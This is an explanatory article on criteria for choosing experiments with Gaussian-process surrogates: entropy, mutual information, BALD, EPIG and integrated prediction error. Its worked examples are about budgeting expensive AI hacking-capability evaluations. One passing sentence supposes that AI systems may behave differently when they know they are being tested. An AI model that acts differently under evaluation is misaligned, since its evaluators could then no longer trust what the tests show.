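# Mutual information and integrated prediction error as criteria for choosing experiments, and their use in AI safety evaluation

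## How a statistical model can choose the next experiment

In sequential experimental design, which machine-learning researchers call active learning, experimenters run a few experiments at a time and use the results so far to choose the next ones. This matters most when experiments are expensive, as many safety tests of AI systems now are. Suppose a team has written 300 tests of an AI system's hacking ability, has run a handful of them, and has money left for 20 more. If it picks the 20 at random, some will be near-duplicates whose results it could have guessed. Instead, the team can fit a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run, to the results it already has. The surrogate predicts the result of each remaining test and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and the team uses those uncertainties to pick the next test.

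### Inputs, results, noise and cost

An experiment has an input, which the team sets, and a result, which it observes. For an AI system, the input consists of the task, the model, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) and the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The result may be a score, a count of completed steps, or a pass or fail. The token budget is an input because results depend on it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a model's capability as a function of the computing power it may use, rather than as a single score at one fixed budget. A surrogate estimates that kind of function.

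Noise is the variation between runs of the same set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who ran only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure.

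Evaluation tasks differ enormously in cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists an agent that completed all 102 tasks of a science benchmark for $0.19, or about a fifth of a cent per task. Stronger models cost more even on ordinary questions. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives an average of $1.67 per task for that OpenAI model. Zero Energy, the hardest of the cyber ranges, is at the high end. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range took five months to build. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with the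 older GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50, so a team cannot know exactly what a run will cost until it is over.

For GPT-6 Astra, one solve of Zero Energy cost as much as some 250 benchmark tasks. At that price, the imagined set of 300 tests would cost nearly $129,000, and the affordable 20 would cost $8,580. Noisy results add to the cost because tests have to be repeated. Hugging Face puts the cost of a broad comparison of agents, with 21,730 runs, at about $40,000, and estimates that running everything eight times would raise it to roughly $320,000. Costs rise most for tests that resemble real work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI measurements in which an agent used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one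 that takes a week.

### Predicting the tests nobody has run

The usual surrogate in this field is the Gaussian process (GP). Geostatisticians used it early on to map quantities measured at scattered sites. They call the method kriging, a name the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to work by Matheron in 1963. A GP treats the unknown results at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with results at nearby inputs correlated. Two tests with similar set-ups should give similar results, so running one helps predict the result of the other.

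A function called the kernel sets how similar. A common choice, for a single input x and with results scaled so that their variance before any testing is 1, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which correlation fades. The correlation is 0.61 between inputs one lengthscale apart and 0.01 between inputs three lengthscales apart. When there are several inputs, each can have its own lengthscale, because results may change quickly with the token budget and hardly at all with the wording of the instructions. The lengthscales, the overall variance and the noise variance σ² are the GP's hyperparameters.

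Suppose the team has run n tests. Write y for the list of their results, measured as differences from the average the team expected beforehand, K for the n-by-n table of kernel values between the inputs already tested, k(x) for the column of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x, and I for the identity matrix. The rules for conditioning normal variables then give a prediction at x, the posterior mean m(x), and its uncertainty, the posterior variance v(x):

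m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Koermer, Loda and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting a simulation campaign for hybrid computer model and field data experiments*, give the same two equations with the noise included in K. The mean is a weighted sum of the results so far, with weights that depend on how the new input correlates with the tested ones. The variance is its value before testing minus a second term, which is the uncertainty removed by testing the earlier inputs.

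For example, let x represent the token budget on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, with x = 1 at 100,000 tokens, x = 3 at ten million and x = 5 at a billion. The lengthscale is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the team has tested only x = 1 and x = 3. The table gives the predictions for two quite different pairs of results.

| Token budget (x) | Mean after results −0.4 and 0.8 | Mean after results 1.5 and −2.0 | Variance, either case |
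|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | −0.35 | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.47 | −1.21 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.98 |

Between the two tested budgets, the variance has dropped to 0.40. At a billion tokens it is still 0.98, almost what it was before any testing, because the nearest result is two lengthscales away. The mean there has also moved back towards zero. In the first case, the surrogate predicts a lower score at a billion tokens than at a hundred million, although the two results show an upward trend. That prediction comes almost entirely from the assumed average, so a team should read the mean and the variance together. Some variance remains even at x = 1 because one noisy run does not determine the true score exactly, so repeating a test can be a sensible next experiment.

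The choice depends on two sets of inputs. The candidate set contains the experiments the team could run next, and the target set contains the inputs at which it wants good predictions. The two sets can differ. For example, a team may care about performance at a billion tokens but be able to afford only runs at a hundred million or fewer. Its candidates then stop at x = 4 while its target is x = 5, so the value of running a candidate lies in what the team would learn about performance at x = 5.

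### Entropy

Variance is one measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the other that matters here. For a quantity with probability density p, it is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Entropy is high when the density is spread out, so that a draw is hard to predict, and low when the density bunches around one value. *Model-based Design for GPs*, another textbook chapter, describes it as a measure of the surprise in random draws. For a normal variable with variance v the integral comes to

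H = ½ log(2πe·v)

The entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance v, not on its mean. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, and halving the standard deviation lowers it by exactly one bit. The entropy of a continuous quantity has no natural zero (it falls without limit as the variance shrinks), so only differences in entropy are meaningful. For n jointly normal results, the determinant of their covariance matrix Σ replaces v, and the constant 2πe is raised to the nth power, giving H = ½ log((2πe)ⁿ |Σ|). The determinant is small when the results are strongly correlated, so a batch of near-duplicate tests has less entropy than a batch of unrelated tests with the same individual variances.

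### A plan that does not depend on the results

The last column of the table is the same for both pairs of results, and would be for any other pair, because the list y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With fixed hyperparameters and Gaussian noise, posterior variance depends on where the team has tested but not on the results.

The effect of a further test is just as predictable. If the team tests x′ next, the variance at any other input x becomes

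v(x) − c(x, x′)² / (v(x′) + σ²)

where c(x, x′) is the covariance that remains between the two inputs after the tests so far. In the example, c between x = 4 and x = 5 is 0.53. A test at x = 5 would therefore lower the variance at x = 4 from 0.66 to 0.40, a fall in entropy of 0.36 bits, whatever score the model obtained. A team that always tests where the variance is highest would go to x = 5 next, and it can work out beforehand that x = 2 and x = 4 will then tie at 0.40.

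It could choose all 20 tests this way before running any. Koermer and colleagues note that, once the hyperparameters are given, average prediction error is a deterministic function of the chosen inputs, so a planner can optimise the whole set at once or add one input at a time. The same is true of entropy, because for normal variables it depends only on the covariances. An adaptive design, in which each result may change the choice of the next experiment, therefore has no advantage here over an order fixed in advance.

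If the team waits for each result before choosing the next test, 20 runs of 42.6 hours each take about five weeks. With a fixed list, the team can start all 20 at once and finish when the slowest one does, so the benefit of using earlier results to choose each test has to justify the delay.

Test results can affect the posterior variance when the team is still learning the hyperparameters, because it normally estimates the lengthscale by choosing the value that makes the results most probable. In the example, the variance at x = 2 is 0.40 with a lengthscale of 1. With the same two tests, it would be 0.97 with a lengthscale of ½ and 0.09 with a lengthscale of 2. Jagged scores suggest a short lengthscale, which calls for tests closer together than smooth scores would. *Model-based Design for GPs* calls this a chicken-or-egg problem, because the best design depends on hyperparameters that can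 only be estimated from the data it produces, and suggests starting with a small experiment to estimate them. The overall variance doesn't cause this problem if the noise scales with it, because a new estimate then multiplies every posterior variance by the same factor and leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged.

In *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (2007), Krause and Guestrin examine when choosing locations one by one, using earlier measurements, does much better than fixing the whole set in advance. They derive a theoretical bound on this advantage for GPs. Their approach uses early measurements partly to learn the kernel's parameters, and once those are known well enough, adapting later choices to the data becomes less useful.

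Waiting for each result before choosing the next test is also worthwhile when results are not Gaussian. *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, notes that the posterior is exact when the noise is additive and Gaussian, and it treats other kinds of observation separately. After a pass-or-fail test, the remaining uncertainty generally depends on whether the test was passed or failed. Early results can also help an evaluator decide how often to repeat each test, because some tasks give nearly the same result every time and others do not, and the evaluator finds out which only by running them. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing, and reports that it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. AISI adds that the savings may be smaller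 where the original plan had fewer runs to spare, as it would for a team with 20 runs.

Even with pass-or-fail results, though, adaptive selection may have only a slight advantage over a good fixed list. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the safety rankings of language models using a fraction of the questions in six benchmarks (100 to 11,435 questions each). Picking questions adaptively for each model cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.9% on the benchmarks where the shortened test could closely match the full ranking. A fixed subset, chosen from other models' answers and reused for each new model, cut it by 80% to 99.8%. Most of the saving seems to have come from knowing which questions were informative. That knowledge required many earlier answers, which a team with a newly written set of tests does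 not have.

All of this assumes that the team only wants to reduce its uncertainty. If it were looking for the single worst failure, it would also use the posterior mean to choose experiments, so each result could change which experiment it runs next even if every hyperparameter were known.

The surrogate provides variances and covariances, but a team that wants to reduce uncertainty still needs a rule for choosing the next test. One long-standing rule is to pick the experiment expected to yield the most information, measured as a fall in entropy. Another is to pick the experiment expected to leave the smallest average prediction error over the target set. These rules can lead to different choices even with the same surrogate and candidates, so the team has to decide which to follow. It also needs to know whether either rule still works for AI systems, whose test results are often just pass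 or fail and which may behave differently because they are being tested.

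## The case for choosing the most informative experiment

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that an experiment is worth the uncertainty it removes on average. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give the measure in its general form. If ψ is the unknown quantity of interest, x the experiment and y its result, the expected information gain is

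EIG(x) = H(ψ) − E[H(ψ | x, y)]

where H is entropy and E averages over the results that might occur, weighted by the surrogate's probabilities for them. This is the mutual information (MI) between ψ and y. A single result can leave a team less certain than it was before. If a team is 95% sure that a model has some skill and the model then fails a test of it, the team may end up near 50%. The average over all possible results, however, is never negative.

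A team can use the measure without specifying what it will do with its findings. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) contrasts the measure with the decision-theoretic approach, which picks the experiment that most lowers the expected loss from later decisions. That approach needs a loss function, but researchers may not have one or may want a surrogate that serves several purposes. AI evaluators are often in this position because the same results may inform a release decision, the design of a safeguard and a public report.

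Lindley's formula does not specify ψ. Researchers have taken ψ to be the whole unknown function, the results at every untested site, or the results at a chosen target set. The resulting criteria are all called "mutual information", but they can lead to quite different choices of experiment.

### Information about the whole function

Let ψ be f, the true function from inputs to results, without noise. MI is symmetric, so what y reveals about f equals what f would reveal about y, which is easier to calculate. Before the run, y is normal with variance v(x) + σ². Someone who already knew f would still be unsure about the noise, which has variance σ². Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

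I(f; y) = ½ ln(2πe(v(x) + σ²)) − ½ ln(2πeσ²) = ½ ln(1 + v(x)/σ²)

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In the token-budget example, the team has tested x = 1 and x = 3, and the noise variance is 0.1. A run at a million tokens (x = 2) would yield 1.17 bits of information about the function, a run at a hundred million (x = 4) would yield 1.46 bits, and a run at a billion (x = 5) would yield 1.72 bits.

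If the noise is the same everywhere, only v(x) matters, so the most informative run is the one with the highest posterior variance. This is the maximum-variance rule, often called ALM, for "active learning MacKay", after David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). Shewry and Wynn had arrived at the same place in 1987 with maximum entropy sampling. Suppose a team can test a few of a finite set of sites V, and call the tested ones A. The entropy of all the results together is fixed, and it splits into two parts:

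H(V) = H(A) + H(V∖A | A)

The last term is the uncertainty left in the untested sites once the team has seen the results at A. To minimize it, the team should choose the A with the largest entropy. If the team chooses one site at a time, it should pick the site with the highest variance given the results so far.

The rule is therefore soundly derived and takes little computation, but it tends to put experiments at the edges of the input space. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, explain that the set with the highest entropy consists of sites whose results are hard to predict from one another, so they lie as far apart as possible. A temperature sensor against a wall wastes the part of its range that lies beyond the wall. The rule favors such sites because, by the identity above, testing a site removes that site's own entropy from the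 remainder, even if the result reveals almost nothing about any other site.

When an experiment has many inputs, most of the input space lies near its boundary. *Sequential Design with Mutual Information for Computer Experiments (MICE)* (Beck and Guillas, 2014) considers a regular grid with ten levels per input, where 59% of the points lie on the boundary with four inputs and 74% with six. For an AI system, boundary points include those with the largest or smallest token budget, or the most or least elaborate scaffold. A team that worries about extremes may be happy to test there, but a team that wants good predictions for ordinary use will spend much of its testing budget on conditions that rarely occur.

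Ranking by variance also fails when some results are noisier than others. Houlsby and colleagues use a more general form, which they call Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD):

BALD(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

Here θ stands for everything unknown in the surrogate, which for a GP is the function itself. The entropies are those of a single result, so there is no need to calculate the entropy of an infinite-dimensional function or refit the surrogate for every possible result. A high score means that the result is uncertain overall, although each plausible value of θ predicts it with little uncertainty.

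For example, suppose the surrogate gives each of two tests a 50% chance of a pass. For the first, it puts all its probability on the model passing at random half the time, while for the second it gives equal weight to pass rates of 95% and 5%. Both results have an entropy of one bit, so maximum entropy sampling scores the tests equally. BALD gives the first test a score of zero and the second 0.71 bits, because the team can learn about the model only from the second.

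### Information about the sites left untested

Caselton and Zidek proposed a different objective in 1984, the information that the tested sites give about all the others:

I(A; V∖A) = H(V∖A) − H(V∖A | A)

This compares the untested sites' entropy before and after the team sees the results at A, so a test earns nothing for removing its own uncertainty. Krause and colleagues build the set greedily, adding at each step the site that raises this quantity most. If R is the set of untested sites other than x, adding x changes the quantity by

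½ ln( var(y | A) / var(y | R) )

The numerator is large when the earlier tests predict the result at x poorly. The denominator is small when results from the remaining untested sites would predict it well, which means that x is related to many of those sites.

Suppose the only possible budgets are x = 1, 2 and 3, with the same kernel and noise as before, and the team has tested none of them. Their variances are equal, so the maximum-variance rule ranks them equally. The greedy MI rule selects x = 2, because testing it gives 0.56 bits of information about the other two budgets, whereas testing x = 1 or x = 3 gives 0.31.

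Finding the best set of a given size is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. Greedy selection comes close to the best set because this kind of MI is submodular, meaning that a test adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it. With three budgets, adding x = 1 to an empty set raises MI by 0.31 bits. Adding it after x = 2 lowers MI by 0.25 bits, because x = 1 is then no longer one of the sites to learn about. Once the team has tested every site, there is nothing left to predict, so MI is zero.

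A classic theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues (1978) says that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a submodular quantity, provided the quantity never falls as the set grows. MI does eventually fall, as the example shows. Krause and colleagues prove that it almost never falls for sets of up to 2k tests, where k is the number the team can afford, if the kernel is continuous, the measurements are noisy and the grid of sites is fine enough. Greedy selection then satisfies

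MI(A) ≥ (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε)

where OPT is the most information any k tests could give and ε can be as small as one likes on a sufficiently fine grid. A version for tests with different costs divides each gain by the cost of the test, after trying every starting set of up to three tests, and has a similar guarantee. It would suit AI evaluations, whose costs can differ by a factor of several hundred.

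In practice, greedy selection can do much better than 63%. Krause and colleagues tested it on temperature readings from 54 sensors at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley. With 16 possible sites, few enough to find the true optimum, greedy choices of one to five sensors were always within 5% of it. On part of the same data, the MI rule placed sensors centrally, while the entropy rule lined them up along the boundary. They report that in larger trials on real sensor data, MI gave more accurate predictions with fewer sensors than entropy and several classical design criteria did.

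The guarantee applies only to information, so a set with 63% of the possible information may have a much larger prediction error than the best set. It also assumes that the kernel is right. Caselton and colleagues themselves warned in 1992 that the criterion needs an accurate joint model of all the sites, and argued against using it where the tested sites account for a large share of the total uncertainty. Krause and colleagues answer that statisticians now know how to estimate such models. That is a fair reply for sensors, where a team can estimate the correlations from a pilot deployment, but a team with a handful of AI test results has no comparable data.

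Beck and Guillas adapted the greedy rule to computer simulations. Their inputs vary continuously, so there is no natural list of sites, and the planner has to scatter points over the input space. Some of these points land close together. If x has a close neighbour among the untested points, the neighbour's result would predict the result at x almost perfectly. The denominator of the ratio is then close to zero, and x gets a high score even if it is close to earlier runs. Adding one stray point to a regular 7-by-7 grid was enough to distort the scores.

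Their algorithm, MICE, stops the denominator from vanishing by adding a "nugget" to it, a constant on the diagonal of the correlation matrix that acts like extra noise. The default is 1, equal to a point's correlation with itself. MICE also draws a new set of points at each step and re-estimates the lengthscales from the results so far.

Beck and Guillas compared MICE with ALM and with ALC, which picks the run that most lowers average prediction error. On a test function with four inputs, the three were about equally accurate for a given number of runs, but ALC took much longer to choose its runs. Greedy MI with almost no nugget was the worst of the sequential methods on this function. On a simulated piston with seven inputs, MICE was the most accurate. On a tsunami simulator with four inputs, where one run took 850 seconds on average, MICE saved roughly 10–20% of the total computing time.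 ALM was more competitive on the largest single error, since large errors often occur at the boundary, where ALM puts most of its runs.

Most of the saving on the tsunami simulator came from choosing runs faster. Beck and Guillas acknowledge that the computation needed to choose a run hardly matters when the run itself is extremely computationally demanding. For a cyber range that takes 15 hours and $168 to attempt, a few extra minutes of calculation are irrelevant. The reason to use MICE there would be accuracy per run, where its lead over ALC was less consistent. Beck and Guillas's version of the 63% guarantee is not useful either, because it subtracts a penalty for the nugget. At the default setting, this penalty is roughly N to the power 3.5 for N runs. For 20 runs, the penalty is more than 30,000, far more information than 20 results could supply, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero.

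A deeper problem with defining information by the untested sites is that greedy MI behaves like ALM when the points are dense and the nugget is very small, as Beck and Guillas show. The untested sites near x would then reveal f(x) almost exactly, so the denominator shrinks to the noise variance and the ratio becomes 1 + v(x)/σ², the same as for information about the whole function. The rule therefore prefers central sites only when the grid is fairly coarse, but the guarantee needs a fine grid.

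Abtini, Helbert and colleagues (2020) found that greedy MI could still take prohibitively long, and devised a faster algorithm that shares calculations between candidates (*Sequential design for prediction with Gaussian process models*). Ehara and Guillas (2022) use MICE within a method that chooses both the next input and the simulator's level of accuracy (*An adaptive strategy for sequential designs of multilevel computer experiments*).

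### Information about the predictions that matter

Bickford Smith and colleagues object to BALD because much of the information an experiment gives about a surrogate's parameters may be irrelevant to the predictions anyone needs. In their example, a GP has a prior variance and a noise variance of 1. The team wants to predict results for inputs between 0 and 1, but it tests at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², where M is large. The tests are so far apart that each is nearly independent of the others and yields about half a bit, so M tests yield about M/2 bits about the function. As M grows, this total goes to infinity, while the information about results between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

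The remedy is to let ψ be the results at a target set. If y* is the list of those results, predictive MI is I(y*; y), the expected fall in their joint entropy from seeing y. With a GP whose hyperparameters are known, this is

I(y*; y) = ½ ln( |Σ*| / |Σ*ₓ| )

where Σ* is the covariance matrix of the target results before the run and Σ*ₓ the one after it. Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, use this criterion to choose physical experiments, and prove that it is closely related to average prediction error when each new run changes little.

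Bickford Smith and colleagues use a variant, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Instead of treating the target results jointly, they draw one target input x* at random from a distribution that the team chooses, and average:

EPIG(x) = E[ I(y; y* | x, x*) ]

For a GP, the term for each target is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two results given the data so far. MacKay proposed a similar average over a fixed set of inputs in 1992, but few people took it up. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) examines both the average and a joint version, which differ when targets overlap. The average counts ten near-identical target tasks ten times, while the joint version counts them as little more than one. The average is appropriate if the duplicates reflect how often users will set that task, and the joint version is appropriate if they are an accident of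 how the team wrote its list.

Suppose the team in the token-budget example expects users to spend no more than a hundred million tokens and gives equal weight to x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The team could still run a test at a billion tokens. The table compares the two kinds of information each run would give.

| Next run (x) | Posterior variance | Information about the whole function (bits) | EPIG for targets 1 to 4 (bits) |
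|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.72 | 0.08 |

The run at a billion tokens gives the most information about the function but the least about the budgets people will use. EPIG favours x = 4. If the team added x = 5 to its targets, EPIG would favour x = 5 too, so the ranking depends on a judgement the team has to make about which budgets people will use.

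Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification problems. In a simulated problem with two inputs, each method could choose 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000. BALD kept choosing points at the extremes and did far worse than random choice. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual points. EPIG did not have these problems. On three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, EPIG matched or beat BALD. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG's lead was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. It still performed well when they drew the targets from the pool instead of from the true task.

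These results are good evidence that information about parameters can mislead when the pool contains many irrelevant candidates. They are weaker evidence for an evaluation team with 20 runs, because the experiments on datasets and digit images could use hundreds of labels that were easy to obtain, and a set of 300 tests written for one purpose contains fewer unusual candidates than 100,000 scattered points. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) also points out that EPIG in its usual GP form ignores what a run would reveal about the hyperparameters, which may be what the team most needs to know early on.

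EPIG doesn't require a GP. *When, Where, How* (2026) calculates it with a tabular foundation model, a neural network that predicts missing entries in a table from the rows in its input. The method adds the candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions at the target inputs change. If no label would change them, the candidate's score is zero.

### Generality and its price

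*Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) notes that MI, unlike the entropy of a continuous quantity, doesn't depend on the scale used to express the unknown. Switching from hours to the logarithm of hours changes the entropy before the experiment and the expected entropy afterwards by the same amount, so the difference between them, which is the MI, stays the same.

Squared error has no such property. Suppose a team wants to predict how long a model takes to break into various networks, with times from minutes to days. In hours, the slow cases dominate the average squared error. In logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts equally whether the true time is ten minutes or ten hours. A rule based on squared error can therefore recommend different tests on the two scales, and MI cannot, as long as the probabilities are the same. (Fitting a new GP to the logarithms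 would change the probabilities, and so might change the MI ranking as well.)

MI also applies to any kind of result, including scores, counts, categories, and passes or failures. Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information*, note that it captures non-linear relationships and works when the posterior has several peaks. A common alternative based on the posterior's covariance heavily penalises such posteriors. Kleinegesse et al. also estimate MI for models that can simulate results but not calculate their probabilities.

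Outside the Gaussian case with known hyperparameters, this generality takes a lot of computation. MI usually has no formula, so planners estimate it by nested simulation. In Zhu and Hainy's version, the outer loop draws a set of parameters from the posterior and simulates the next result and the target results. For each simulated outcome, an inner loop draws many more sets of parameters to estimate how probable that outcome was. The program repeats all this for every candidate in every round.

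With S outer and J inner draws, the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/S + 1/J². Even with the best split of draws between the loops, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many draws, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also biased for any finite J, and the bias may differ between candidates enough to change their ranking. Still, when each test costs hundreds of dollars, the simulation is likely to be a small part of the total cost.

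Dependence on the model is harder to fix. MacKay warns in his abstract that all his criteria assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Every figure in bits is an expected information gain computed from the surrogate, so it shifts with the assumed lengthscale just as posterior variance does. In the token-budget example, the 1.17 bits for a run at a million tokens would be 0.45 with a lengthscale of 2 and 1.71 with a lengthscale of ½.

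## The case for choosing the experiment that most reduces average prediction error

A team fits a surrogate to predict the results of tests it doesn't have the resources to run. Supporters of integrated mean squared prediction error (IMSPE) therefore conclude that the best next test is the one that makes those predictions most accurate on average. They see no value in information that doesn't improve the predictions.

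If the surrogate is right, the posterior mean is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, and that error equals the posterior variance v(x). IMSPE averages it over the inputs that matter:

IMSPE = ∫ v(x) w(x) dx

The weight function w represents how much the team cares about each prediction. It is never negative and integrates to 1. When the target set is a finite list t₁, t₂, and so on, the integral becomes the sum of the variances v(tⱼ) weighted by wⱼ.

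The square root of IMSPE has the same units as the result. In the token-budget example, with tests at x = 1 and x = 3 and equal weights on x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, IMSPE is 0.31 and its square root is 0.56. If one unit stands for 10 percentage points of a benchmark score, the typical prediction error is 5.6 points. A run at x = 4 would lower it to 4.0 points. Whoever pays for the run can judge whether a 1.6-point reduction is worth the price, which is harder to judge from the 0.27 bits that EPIG gives for the same run.

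### From coefficients to predictions

The idea is older than Gaussian processes. In a linear model, the result is a weighted sum of known functions of the input, f(x), plus noise, and the experimenter estimates the weights, or coefficients. If the rows of a matrix F hold f(x) for each tested input, the covariance matrix of the estimates is σ²(FᵀF)⁻¹. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and so the total variance of the coefficients. An I-optimal design minimises the average variance of the predictions, which is

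σ² tr((FᵀF)⁻¹M)

where M is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the inputs of interest. The two criteria agree when M is the identity matrix. *Model-based Design for GPs* describes IMSPE as a generalisation of A-optimality.

Leatherman, Dean and Santner (2014), in *Designs for Computer Experiments that Minimize the Weighted Integrated Mean Square Prediction Error*, credit two 1989 papers by Sacks and colleagues with using IMSPE to plan runs of computer simulators. David Cohn then applied the idea to neural networks, choosing one run at a time, so the one-step IMSPE rule is often called ALC, for "active learning Cohn". Cohn (1996), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, concluded that such methods would not solve every problem but had much to offer where the heavy computation was acceptable. The computation was heavy because the networks need retraining after every new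 result. Seo and colleagues adapted the rule in 2000 to GPs, for which it takes much less computation, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

As noted earlier, a drawback of working in the units of the result is that the ranking of candidates can change when a team measures break-in times in hours instead of log hours. Supporters of IMSPE can reply that the scale should reflect what the team cares about. If an error of one hour matters equally everywhere, the team should use hours, and if an error of a factor of two matters equally everywhere, it should use log hours. This reply works when the team knows which it wants, but less well when there are several kinds of result. To average errors over both scores and times, the team must decide how many percentage points matter as much as an hour, which mutual information doesn't require. Measuring error in hours while modelling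 log hours also makes the variance depend on the predicted time, so the team can no longer fix the whole order of tests in advance.

### What one more test is worth

With c again standing for the posterior covariance, averaging the earlier formula for the fall in variance over the targets gives the expected fall in IMSPE:

G(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ c(tⱼ, x)² / (v(x) + σ²)

The one-step rule is to run the candidate with the largest G. A candidate whose result is very uncertain but unrelated to any target has a gain of zero. The sign of the covariance doesn't matter, because the formula squares it. In the example, the covariance between x = 2 and x = 4 is −0.17. They lie on either side of the test at x = 3, so if the score at x = 2 is higher than predicted, the surrogate's prediction at x = 4 goes down. Testing x = 2 still reduces the uncertainty at x = 4.

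The table shows how far each possible run would lower the variance at each of the four targets.

| Next run (x) | Fall at x = 1 | Fall at x = 2 | Fall at x = 3 | Fall at x = 4 | Average fall, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.324 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| 3 (repeat) | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.260 | 0.066 |

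With equal weights, the best run is x = 4, at a hundred million tokens. The maximum-variance rule would choose x = 5, which has less than half the gain. If users spent a million tokens twice as often as a hundred million, the team could give x = 2 twice the weight of x = 4, and x = 2 would then be the best run.

Weights also let the criterion account for targets that the team cannot test, such as x = 5. If all the weight is on x = 5, a run at x = 4 would lower the variance there from 0.98 to 0.61, while a run at x = 2 would lower it by less than 0.01.

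Average prediction error can be low even when some predictions are bad. Suppose the 300 hacking tests consist of ten families of 29 near-identical tests and ten tests unlike any other. Every test starts with a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the team can make 20 runs. The first run in a family lowers the variance of all 29 tests to 0.09. A second run in the same family lowers the sum of their variances by a further 1.26, while running one of the ten unusual tests lowers the sum by only 0.91. The rule therefore uses all 20 runs on the families, two in each. IMSPE falls to 0.08, but the team has learned nothing about the ten unusual tests. Running one test from each family and all ten unusual tests would have lowered every test's variance to 0.09, with an IMSPE only slightly higher, at 0.09.

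A small change in the weights would fix this. If each unusual test counted one and a half times as much as an ordinary one, the rule would run all ten unusual tests before returning to any family. The team could also give equal weight to each family rather than to each test. Either way, the team has to recognise the unusual tests beforehand and decide that they matter. Weights can also depend on the surrogate's predictions. For example, threshold-weighted IMSPE gives the most weight to inputs whose results may lie near a chosen limit.

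### Fewer runs at the boundary

With many targets, or a continuous range of them, the sum could be slow to calculate. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, give a formula that avoids it for several common kernels. For a prior variance of 1 and equal weights over a rectangular input space,

IMSPE = 1 − tr((K + σ²I)⁻¹W)

Each entry of W is the integral over x of k(a, x)k(b, x), for two tested inputs a and b. For the kernel used here, with one input scaled to run from 0 to 1, the integral is

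W(a, b) = (ℓ√π/2) exp(−(a − b)²/4ℓ²) [erf((1 − m)/ℓ) + erf(m/ℓ)]

where m is the midpoint of a and b, and erf is the error function, which most software includes. When there are several inputs, the integrals for each input are multiplied together. The formula for adding one more run is the gain G above with its square expanded. Binois and colleagues also give its derivatives, so a program can search a continuous input space quickly for the best next run.

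The term in square brackets explains why the rule tends to avoid the boundary. Before any testing, the gain from a run at x is W(x, x)/(1 + σ²). If the lengthscale is short compared with the range, the bracket is close to 2 in the middle and close to 1 at either end. The gain from a run at an end is therefore about half as large, because half of the inputs it could have given information about lie outside the range. With two inputs, the gain in a corner is about a quarter of the gain in the middle, and with six inputs it is about 1/64. The maximum-variance rule does not account for this, because it scores a run only by the uncertainty at the run itself, which tends to be highest at the boundary, where there are earlier tests on only one side.

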